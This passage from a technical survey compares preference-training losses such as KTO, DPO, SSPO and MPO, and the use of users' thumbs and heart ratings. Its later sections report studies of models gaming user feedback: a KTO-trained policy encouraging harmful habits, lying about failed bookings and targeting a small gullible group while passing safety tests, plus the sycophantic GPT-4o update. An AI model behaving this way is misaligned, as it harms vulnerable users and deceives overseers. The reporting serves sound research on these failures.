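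Without the added 0.9, all the losses were equally accurate at every network size. With it, the two kinds of loss differed little in a network with one hidden unit, pairs did better with three units, and the difference disappeared with more than four. In the real Llama 8B models, too, scores varied more from prompt to prompt after training on pairs.

The pattern resembles the language-model results, with small gaps at the extremes and a larger one in between. But nothing measures in advance whether a task is easy, hard or intermediate for a given model. Gorbatovski and colleagues class the 3-billion-parameter model as too weak for UltraFeedback and more than strong enough for summaries only after seeing that the gap was small on both. A theory that flexible could fit almost any result. Still, the theory is consistent with the missing partition function, since single answers don't cancel a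 prompt's level.

### Contradictory preferences

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two theorems to explain why KTO could beat DPO on the same data. One is the earlier result on raters who contradict each other. A majority share p prefers answer A, and the rest prefer answer B. The average DPO loss is lowest when A's implied reward exceeds B's by log(p / (1 − p)), which multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. The optimal DPO policy therefore favors the minority's answer only if the reference model already made B more than 58 times as likely as A. The table gives this threshold for other values.

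| Share preferring A | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 55% | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 60% | 2.3 | 58 |
| 70% | 5.4 | about 4,800 |

At the usual β of 0.1, DPO goes against a clear majority preference only when the reference model gives the less popular answer a far higher probability. Such a large gap should be rare between one-word answers but is common between long ones. If A is B plus a closing sentence of 12 tokens, each with probability 0.7, then B is roughly 70 times as likely as A. The ratio matters less for long answers, because the model would almost never write either one word for word.

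KTO with equal weights raises A relative to B whatever the reference model prefers. The proof assumes that A and B are the only possible answers, and it depends on the weights being equal. Suppose a developer sets λ_D to 2 and λ_U to 1 because bad examples outnumber good ones elsewhere in the data. With p = 0.6, the net upward push is 0.6 · 2 − 0.4 = 0.8 on A and 0.4 · 2 − 0.6 = 0.2 on B. Because the two probabilities must sum to one, A gains on B only if 0.8 · π(B|x) exceeds 0.2 · π(A|x), as long as both answers are about equally far from the baseline. Once A is more than four times as likely as B, the update shifts probability back toward B, the minority's answer.

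Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute KTO's results on human data to noise and contradiction in that data, and suggest that AI ratings are noisy enough to explain its results on UltraFeedback. But the tuned comparison also used UltraFeedback, and the pairwise losses did better in it. On Anthropic-HH, which contains human disagreement, KTO gained less than DPO. So noise in the data doesn't predict which method does better. A proper test would flip a known share of the labels and tune both methods at each noise level, which none of these comparisons did.

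### Equal preferences, different values

The other theorem is that preferences can't reveal how satisfied people are. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and −1 under one reward function, and 5 and 3 under another. The difference is 2 in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 88% of raters choose the better answer, and the optimal policy is the same. KTO's value function distinguishes the two cases if the baseline stays at zero. With β = 1, the values are 0.73 and 0.27 under the first function. Under the second they are 0.99 and 0.95, so users would be happy with either answer.

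The theorem assumes that the baseline stays fixed while the rewards change. That would fit a person whose standards come from elsewhere, such as a rival chatbot. But KTO's baseline is meant to be the average reward over the policy's answers. If the policy gives both answers equally often, that average is 0 under one reward function and 4 under the other, and the answers have the same values under both functions, 0.73 and 0.27.

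Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain why human judges favored KTO by a wider margin than GPT-4 did, but it is hard to see how. Both reward functions produce the same comparisons, and therefore the same labels after splitting, so KTO has no more information than DPO about which function is true. The theorem is a reason to ask people whether they are satisfied, but it can't explain a better result from data collected without asking them.

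### When to use which

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for data with single labels, which DPO can't use. For pairs, they recommend DPO if the preferences contain little noise or contradiction and KTO otherwise. The tuned results support their advice for clean pairs. A developer with careful comparisons, a model of 7 billion parameters or more, and the compute to search for good settings should expect a pairwise loss to outperform a single-label loss by a few points. The choice hardly matters with a small model or an easy task.

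The case for using KTO on noisy pairs is weaker than the recommendation implies. It is strongest when the errors are random and β is large enough for the gradient to fade on answers that the policy fits badly. If raters disagree because they want different things, DPO stops at a finite margin, while KTO keeps pushing the policy toward the majority's preference. A developer who can't run a hyperparameter search should at least give each method its own recommended learning rate, because using the same rate for both can determine which method scores higher.

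Single labels have a clear advantage when both answers in a pair are bad, because someone who rates the answers separately can mark both as undesirable. DPO can only learn that one is better than the other, and automatically splitting the pair into single labels marks the better one as desirable.

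## When comparisons are scarce

Training on pairs tends to work slightly better when a developer already has them. But a developer with a fixed budget has to choose which labels to buy, and often has many thumbs ratings and only a few comparisons.

### What two thumbs and one comparison tell

A comparison requires reading two answers, so it should cost about as much as rating both. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) paid about 0.6 cents per rating from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1.3 cents per comparison, which included a second run with the answers in reverse order. They paid human workers about 17 cents per judgement. Expert comparisons cost far more, at $10 to $30 each according to earlier papers cited by Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*.

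So for the price of one comparison, a developer can get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each of the two answers. Which purchase tells more depends on how good the model already is. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes are equally likely. If raters make no mistakes and the two answers are good or bad independently of each other, the amounts are:

| Share of answers that are good | Pairs where the two thumbs differ | Information in two thumbs | Information in one comparison |
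|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.00 bits | up to 1 bit |
| 70% | 42% | 1.76 bits | up to 1 bit |
| 90% | 18% | 0.94 bits | up to 1 bit |

As the model improves, most of its answers get a thumbs-up, so there are fewer pairs in which the ratings show which answer is better. Raters can still choose between two good answers by comparing them directly.

Comparisons don't record how much each prompt matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this with two policies, one better on the first of two prompts and the other better on the second. Two people can agree on the better answer to each prompt and still want different policies, because one of them cares more about the first prompt. Their comparisons are identical, so no training method can use them to choose the right policy for both people. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings help a little, since they can show that the worse answer is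 unacceptable on one prompt and fine on the other.

### Speed and agreement

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven tasks with 100 online workers each. Some workers gave every item a number, while others saw the items in pairs and chose the one they thought had the higher value. The researchers converted the numbers into choices to compare the two versions. The tasks on taglines and search results had no correct answers, so their error is the rate at which workers disagreed.

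| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
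| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing did better than scoring on every task, but the times are for whole tasks, not single answers. If each item appeared in only one pair, the workers who compared gave half as many answers as those who scored, and a single comparison took longer than a single score for taglines, circles and search results. Taglines and search results are the tasks most like judging a chatbot's reply, and they had two of the smaller gaps in error between the methods.

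Shah and colleagues also derive limits on the error after many judgements. With either format, the expected squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of judgements, so comparisons are better when their noise is low enough. The theory doesn't give a usable threshold for that noise, because the upper and lower limits for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers.

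In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings, then converted the ratings into choices on the same pairs. All five experts on a panel agreed on 42.4% of the direct comparisons and 28.7% of the converted ones. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.373 and 0.306 respectively.

The experts used the rating scale very differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5. If they gave a thumbs up or down instead, a strict rater and a generous one would give opposite labels to the same middling painting, though they might rank all the paintings in the same order.

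In this study, the comparisons produced better agreement but took about 108 hours, while the ratings took about 7. A comparison took only slightly longer than a rating, but each expert compared 612 pairs and rated only 50 paintings. The study therefore doesn't show which format makes better use of an expert's time. Preference data usually don't require so many comparisons, because a prompt with two answers needs only one.

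### When ratings and comparisons conflict

Bansal and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons for 500 pairs of chatbot answers. The table shows how often each combination of ratings and comparison occurred after they merged three people's judgements of each item.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
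| First rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs, and about 33% would match by chance. Most of the conflicts involve a tie in one format. The formats produced opposite winners for 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

Some of this conflict is ordinary disagreement between people, because different workers did the rating and the comparing. Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same scoring, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time, so changing the format led to about as much disagreement as changing the worker. The format may still have had some effect of its own, since judgements combined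 from several workers should agree more often than one worker's do.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the same people rate two answers and then compare them. The ratings and comparisons conflicted much less, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of the preference. The raters could see both answers while rating, which probably helped. When Bansal and colleagues collected ratings with both answers in view, 58% of the resulting preferences disagreed with those from separate ratings, the kind users give with a thumbs up or down.

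Even in the NVIDIA data, raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels would hide more of these preferences than a five-point scale does. For example, if only a score of 5 counts as a thumbs-up, answers rated 4 and 1 get the same label.

Reliable comparisons also cost more than the price of a single judgement suggests. Wang and colleagues found moderate agreement on the raw preferences, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Agreement rose to 0.878 after they removed outlying judgements and discarded roughly 30% of the tasks as too uncertain. Because most tasks had at least three raters, each usable pair took more than four judgements on average.

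They then trained reward models on both kinds of label. The best model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7. Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave 93.7. Collecting both labels is therefore attractive when the rater has already read both answers. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collects a preference between the two answers, along with yes-or-no labels on whether each one leaks sensitive information or omits something relevant.

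The format of the final test can also favour one kind of training. Bansal and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the results, the gains were about 4 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings. The comparison data cost four times as much. Most studies of KTO and DPO report win rates from comparisons, which may give training on comparisons a small advantage.

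### Labelling a large set from a few pairs

Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), from Lee and colleagues, supplements a small set of comparisons with a large set of single, unlabeled answers. The policy labels these answers itself during training.

1. Give every answer a score, which is β times its average log-probability per token. There is no reference model.
2. Train on the pairs with a loss like DPO's that asks the preferred answer to lead by a fixed margin.
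3. Estimate how the scores of preferred and rejected answers in the batch are distributed, and find the threshold that would misclassify the fewest. A moving average keeps the threshold steady.
4. Label each unpaired answer good if its standardized score is above the threshold and bad otherwise.
5. Train on those labels with a cross-entropy loss, using the threshold as the baseline.
6. Shift weight from the pairs to the unpaired answers as training goes on.

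The weight on the pairs at step τ is max(γ_min, e^(−λτ)), where γ_min is the share of pairs in the data. The weight starts near 1 and, with λ = 0.001, halves about every 693 steps until it reaches γ_min, which is 0.029 for 611 pairs and 20,786 unpaired answers.

The theoretical claim is that a threshold exists that puts every preferred answer in the pairs above it and every rejected one below it, with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for n pairs if

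n · (e^(−t₁²/2σ²) + e^(−t₂²/2σ²)) ≤ α

where t₁ and t₂ are the distances from the threshold to the mean scores of the two classes, and both classes have spread σ. For 611 pairs and α = 0.05, each distance must be about 4.5σ, so the means must be nine standard deviations apart. Scores that far apart hardly need a theorem. The proof also covers only the pairs, while the method applies the threshold to answers from another source.

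Lee and colleagues took 1% or 10% of the UltraFeedback pairs and added 10% of UltraChat, a set of ordinary instruction-following conversations. They trained the DPO and KTO models on the pairs alone. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-7B, 611 pairs | Mistral-7B, 6,113 pairs | Llama-3 8B, 611 pairs | Llama-3 8B, 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 13.0 |
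| KTO | 16.4 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| DPO plus SFT on UltraChat | 26.5 | 29.5 | – | – |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 | 14.8 | 20.7 |

On Mistral, SSPO with 611 pairs easily beat DPO and KTO with ten times as many. But DPO did almost as well when it was also trained to imitate the UltraChat answers, so nearly all of the gain came from the extra text. The labels SSPO assigned to those answers added 0.2 to 0.5 points. If the policy labelled most of them good, the two methods would have been doing nearly the same thing.

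A wrong threshold could seriously harm training. Suppose half of the 20,786 unpaired answers are good, with scores averaging 1 for good answers and −1 for bad ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in each class. A threshold of 0 mislabels about 3,300 answers. A threshold of 1 mislabels about 5,400, nearly all of them good. Training then lowers the scores of these good answers, so they look even more like bad answers at the next step. The pairs can correct this early on, but their influence fades as their weight shrinks.

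The loss worsens this problem by giving the most weight to the least certain labels. The weight on an answer labelled good is proportional to σ(threshold − score), which is 0.5 at the threshold and 0.05 three units above it. Lee and colleagues describe the signal far above the threshold as strong, but by their own formula it is weak. The score also depends on the prompt, since an excellent answer about an obscure subject may contain many improbable words. A threshold learned on one set of prompts can therefore be wrong for another.

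Self-labelling can amplify something other than the labels. In one test, Lee and colleagues trained a small model to prefer the shortest word in a list to the longest, but swapped half of the labels at random, so the labels contained no information about the preference. With ten pairs, SSPO still reached 75.7% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for DPO. Lee and colleagues count this as robustness to noise. More likely, the model began with some tendency to favour short words, or picked it up by luck, and then reinforced it. If so, an equally strong tendency to favour long words would have grown too.

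### Using both signals in one loss

A combined loss can use comparisons and single labels without inventing any. The best-known case is mixed preference optimization (MPO), which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, developed for InternVL2, a family of models that read both images and text:

L_MPO = 0.8 · L_DPO + 0.2 · L_BCO + 1 · L_SFT

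The DPO term trains the model on which answer is better, and the BCO term trains it on whether each answer is good. The SFT term is the average −log π per token of the preferred answer. It counters a general decline in the answers' probabilities, which neither DPO nor BCO penalizes.

The training data were about three million automatically built pairs. For questions with a known answer, the preferred answer was a correct solution and the rejected answer an incorrect one. For open questions, the preferred answer was the model's own reply. The researchers made the rejected answer by keeping the first half of that reply and having the model finish it without seeing the image. All three loss terms used these pairs, so MPO's success isn't direct evidence about the effect of adding a separate log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

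The ablation used M3CoT, a set of science and reasoning questions with images. The table shows accuracy when the model answered directly and when it reasoned in writing first.

| Training | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (InternVL2-8B) | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| SFT | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| DPO | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| BCO | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| DPO + BCO | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| DPO + SFT | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| BCO + SFT | 77.4 | 78.4 |
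| All three (MPO) | 77.7 | 79.1 |

With reasoning, adding either the BCO term or the SFT term to DPO raised its score by about six points, and adding the third term then helped very little. After training on the full dataset, MPO matched or beat both DPO + SFT and BCO + SFT on only three of eight benchmarks. The case for using all three terms is therefore weak. There is a strong case for adding at least one term to DPO, because plain DPO produced gibberish or repetition with no readable answer in 16.4% of responses, compared with 0.4% for DPO + SFT and 0.3% for MPO. Some of these failures may come from the learning rate of 5e-6, which was the same for every method and is high for DPO.

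MPO raised InternVL2-8B's score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, from 58.3 to 67.0. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) describes another image-and-text model trained with the same three-part loss before reinforcement learning.

### A choice with 1,000 pairs and 50,000 thumbs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 careful comparisons and a log of 50,000 thumbs ratings, with one rated answer per prompt.

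| Method | Use of the pairs | Use of the thumbs log | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | All 1,000 | None | 1,000 comparisons cover the prompts that matter |
| KTO or BCO | Split into 2,000 labels | All 50,000 labels | One baseline suits all prompts, and thumbs reflect quality |
| DPO + SFT | All 1,000 | Thumbs-ups only | Approved answers are worth imitating |
| SSPO | All 1,000 | All 50,000 answers, but not their labels | A threshold learned on the pairs suits the log |
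| DPO + BCO | All 1,000 | All 50,000 labels | Comparisons and thumbs measure much the same quality |

SSPO is a poor fit because it would replace users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels with guesses. That makes sense only if the guesses are more accurate than the labels, which is possible when users rate carelessly or for the wrong reasons. DPO + SFT is the obvious method to try first, because it is simple and got almost all of SSPO's benefit on Mistral. However, it ignores the thumbs-downs, and DPO + BCO is the natural way to add them.

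Combining pairs with thumbs ratings takes some care. If the developer mixes them at random and draws 32 examples per batch, 53% of the batches contain no pairs. Putting 8 pairs and 24 thumbs ratings in every batch fixes that, but one pass over the log then repeats each pair about 17 times, and the policy may memorize them. A compromise is to use two pairs per batch and give the DPO term more weight. None of these studies tested such a mixture on a real log of thumbs ratings, so the developer would need to find the right proportions by experiment.

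The developer should keep perhaps 200 of the pairs out of training and use them to test the thumbs ratings. After training the policy on the log alone, the developer can measure how often it gives the preferred answer in a held-out pair a higher implied reward than the rejected one. A score near 50% would mean that the policy has learned little from the ratings about which answers careful raters prefer, and that the rest of the budget should go to comparisons. With 200 pairs the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the test can distinguish 65% from chance but not from 62%.

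## Training on feedback from users

The main practical argument for unpaired methods is that products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in bulk. However, most users never rate responses, and training on the ratings can reinforce behavior the developer doesn't want.

### Who clicks and who stays silent

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat assistant for programmers, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of the conversations. Users of the public chatbot BlenderBot rated messages more often. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 31% of them gave some feedback, with a thumbs-up on 2.6% of the bot's messages and a thumbs-down on 2.2%. These ratings were informative, since crowdworkers judged liked messages good more often than other messages, and disliked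 ones much less often. They also judged 82.5% of the unrated messages good, so a missing rating usually didn't mean that a message was bad.

Missing ratings skew a feedback log when satisfied and dissatisfied users rate answers at different rates. Suppose 80% of answers satisfy the user, but satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 5%. Out of 10,000 answers, the log gets 80 thumbs-ups and 100 thumbs-downs, an approval rate of 44%. As with the thumbs-ups lost to faulty logging, a larger λ_D can correct this if the developer knows the two rating rates. But suppose both groups rate 5% of the time when they chat for company. The log then shows 80% approval for companionship and 44% for everything else, although the answers are equally good. Reweighting prompts, as described earlier for mismatched data, can help with that, but not when people asking the same question are more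 likely to rate a warm answer than a dry one of the same quality.

The mix of raters can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classified more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude from late 2024 to late 2025, looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The share of such conversations rose, most sharply around June 2025. This may be because better models give people fewer plain failures to report, so personal and emotional conversations make up more of the ratings. The study could not separate this effect from real changes in the models or their users.

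### What a heart emoji rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model on users' reactions and then measured the effect on real users. They used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages get one. They trained a classifier on a million examples to predict this reaction, treating every message without a heart as a negative. The classifier was one of three reward models for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside one for helpfulness and one for safety. The labels were unpaired and binary, although the method wasn't KTO.

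Two findings supported relying on hearts as feedback. New users who gave hearts more often on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. The classifier's average score also had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. In the live test that followed, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
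|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version learned to end conversations, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn while the user kept replying. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The tone became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

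The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The goodbyes and the lower helpfulness affected even users who never click. The classifier was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to offset the penalty on refusals, and on a small weight for the Love reward to limit the other problems.

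### Training KTO on users who can be gamed

An annoying goodbye is a mild failure. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked how much worse things could get, and used KTO to find out. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeated these steps until the ratings stopped improving:

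1. The current policy talks to simulated users.
2. A second language model plays the user and scores the policy's messages from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations become desirable examples and the bottom sixteenth undesirable ones. The rest count as unrated.
4. The policy trains on these examples with KTO for one pass, and the next round begins.

They built four kinds of conversation in which a bad answer could earn a good rating.

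| Environment | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim the booking worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, and rates later messages higher after trying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user toward it |
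| Political questions | The question reveals the user's politics | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. One of the policy's replies to a pharmacist with a lottery habit described taking medicine from work to sell as a kind of temporary loan. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed the same problems. Llama also developed them in early trials that trained it only to imitate the top-rated conversations, though more slowly and less reliably. The problems could therefore arise without KTO or thumbs-down ratings.

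In those runs, every simulated user gave what Williams and colleagues call gameable feedback, meaning that harmful behavior could win the user's approval. That is plausible for a hidden booking error, which anyone would miss, but not for therapy, where many people would reject encouragement to use drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users gameable. A short profile, like a chatbot's memory of earlier chats, described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

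The loss helps explain why 2% was enough. The profile is part of the prompt, so the policy can raise an answer's probability for one kind of user and lower it for another, and the good ratings from the other 98% do little to prevent this. The selection rule may also contribute. If the top sixteenth (6.25%) is drawn from all conversations together, as the published algorithm describes, gameable users who gave the highest scores could supply up to a third of the desirable examples.

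The word "gullible" in a profile could have made gameable users easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. In one version, the profiles differed only in favorite color, and the policy learned that users who liked red were gameable and those who liked blue were not. It learned this faster than with the original profiles, perhaps because describing a user as gullible made the model more cautious at first. In another version, nothing in the opening distinguished the two groups, so the policy had to identify gameable users during the conversation. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

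### Fixes that failed or backfired

They first tried adding ordinary safety data to every training round, splitting the pairs in two public safety datasets into desirable and undesirable examples. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behavior in therapy conversations hardly declined. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity did improve, so the model looked safer than it was. The tests were weak detectors even without the added safety data. Training on gameable users often left the scores unchanged, and with 2% gameable users the model's scores were indistinguishable from the original's.

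They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried a plain instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that turned vetoed conversations into undesirable examples. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In booking assistance, the policy stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often missed this, although its instructions included the fact that users couldn't see the tool's errors.

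A weak judge explains the result in therapy talk less well, because the vetoes removed most of the harmful conversations there. The policy still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that had passed, so filtering examples individually evidently doesn't stop a trend across them.

The users in this study were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic. The booking tool fails every time, and harmful choices in action advice lead to good experiences. The simulated users also rated every conversation, whereas real users mostly don't rate theirs, and nobody knows whether gameable users give ratings more or less often than others. The experiment shows that a model trained with KTO can learn to find and exploit a small vulnerable group if the group's ratings reach the training data, but not how often that happens in a real product.

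There is some evidence that real users' reactions can have the same flaw. *Who's in Charge?* found conversations in which people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and soon regretted it, and others in which people acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, mostly without any sign of regret. A rating given before the message is sent can't reflect the later regret, and someone who still believes the theory has no reason to click thumbs-down. Both kinds of case were very rare.

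### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user ratings causing problems in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled it out on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. On April 27 OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

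OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, and that the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company calls this an early assessment. It published no experiment that removes the thumbs signal and keeps the other changes, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

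OpenAI did not report using KTO or any other loss for unpaired labels. The episode is therefore evidence about thumbs ratings as a training signal, not about how well KTO handles them compared with other methods.

The failed checks before launch matter as much as the training. The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the favorable results from the offline tests and user trial. Its trials with users measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Thumbs ratings were thus part of both the training reward and the evidence for launching, so a model that has learned to please the users who give ratings will do well on both.

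OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider an opt-in trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Han and colleagues warn, however, that very long-term signals such as user retention are much harder to model than heart reactions.

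### Do users really prefer flattery?

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people reward agreement and models learn to agree. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested whether people reward agreement, using three sets of comparisons. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons, less agreeable in 19.8%, and tied in the rest. Much of the preference for agreement concerned true claims, where agreeing is the right response.

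The exceptions depended on who was judging. When the user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values across five countries, disfavored it by 2.3 points. These are votes on pairs, and thumbs ratings may behave differently, but Chatbot Arena's voters resemble the people who click thumbs in a product more than paid annotators do.

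*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models, using three tests. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is evidence against blaming preference training in general, but it doesn't rule out user ratings as a cause of sycophancy. The three models used DPO or the related method APO, and the study did not test a reward built from a product's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

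Memory may also affect sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A profile also let the policy in the therapy experiment identify its targets.

### KTO on click logs at OPPO

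User feedback is easier to use when a click is close to the product's purpose. ToolRec suggests follow-up requests in Xiaobu, an OPPO phone assistant with more than 150 million monthly users. A user who asks about a slow phone might see "Clear device cache" and tap it. In *ToolRec*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used KTO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on these taps. They labelled a set of suggestions desirable if the user tapped any of them and undesirable otherwise. They couldn't use DPO because the same user rarely sees two sets in the same context.

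Each example's KTO loss gets its own weight, built from two parts. One reflects how much the click or its absence reveals about this user, whose usual click rate is c:

clicked: 1 − 0.25 · tanh((c − 0.07) / s)

not clicked: 1 + 0.25 · tanh((c − 0.07) / s)

Here s measures how much click rates vary between users, and 0.07 is the click rate that three quarters of users fall below. A tap therefore counts for more than 1 when the user rarely clicks, as does an ignored suggestion when the user often clicks. The other part favors suggestions that run a function on the phone. If the user taps such a suggestion, this part equals 2.25^(p³), where p is the function's popularity percentile on a scale from 0 to 1. Its value is 1.11 for a function of median popularity and 2.25 for the most popular. It is 0 if the user ignores such a suggestion and 1 in all other cases.

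The final weight is the larger of the two parts for clicked examples and the smaller for unclicked ones. The second part is never below 1 for a clicked example or above 1 for an unclicked one, so it overrides every adjustment for frequent clickers, a consequence the paper doesn't discuss. Only the adjustments for rare clickers remain, which raise the weight of their clicked examples to as much as 1.25 and lower the weight of their unclicked examples to as little as 0.75. All the remaining changes strengthen clicked examples or weaken unclicked ones, much as a higher λ_D would, but Luo and colleagues report no run of plain KTO with a higher λ_D for comparison.

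In a live test of the system from April 21 to 27, 2026, each model received 5% of the traffic. A language model judged the relevance of 1,000 suggestions from each.

| Model | Clicks | Click rate | Relevance | Click rate, frequent clickers | Click rate, rare clickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1,063,499 | 30.95% | 97.1% | 83.30% | 9.39% |
| SFT | 1,069,529 | 30.98% | 95.9% | 83.20% | 9.38% |
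| Plain KTO | 1,100,807 | 31.67% | 95.6% | 84.17% | 9.04% |
| ToolRec | 1,113,871 | 31.98% | 95.7% | 83.58% | 9.45% |

ToolRec got 4.7% more clicks than the untuned model. Plain KTO accounts for about three quarters of that gain, while SFT barely helped. Relevance fell slightly for all three trained models, but with 1,000 suggestions each, the drop could be due to chance.

It is uncertain how much the weights add, because the gain over plain KTO differed so much between two tests a week apart. In this test, ToolRec's click rate was 1% higher than plain KTO's in relative terms. In the second, which gave each model 2% of traffic, it was 5.7% higher. Each part of the weighting helped alone in the second test, and the two together helped more.

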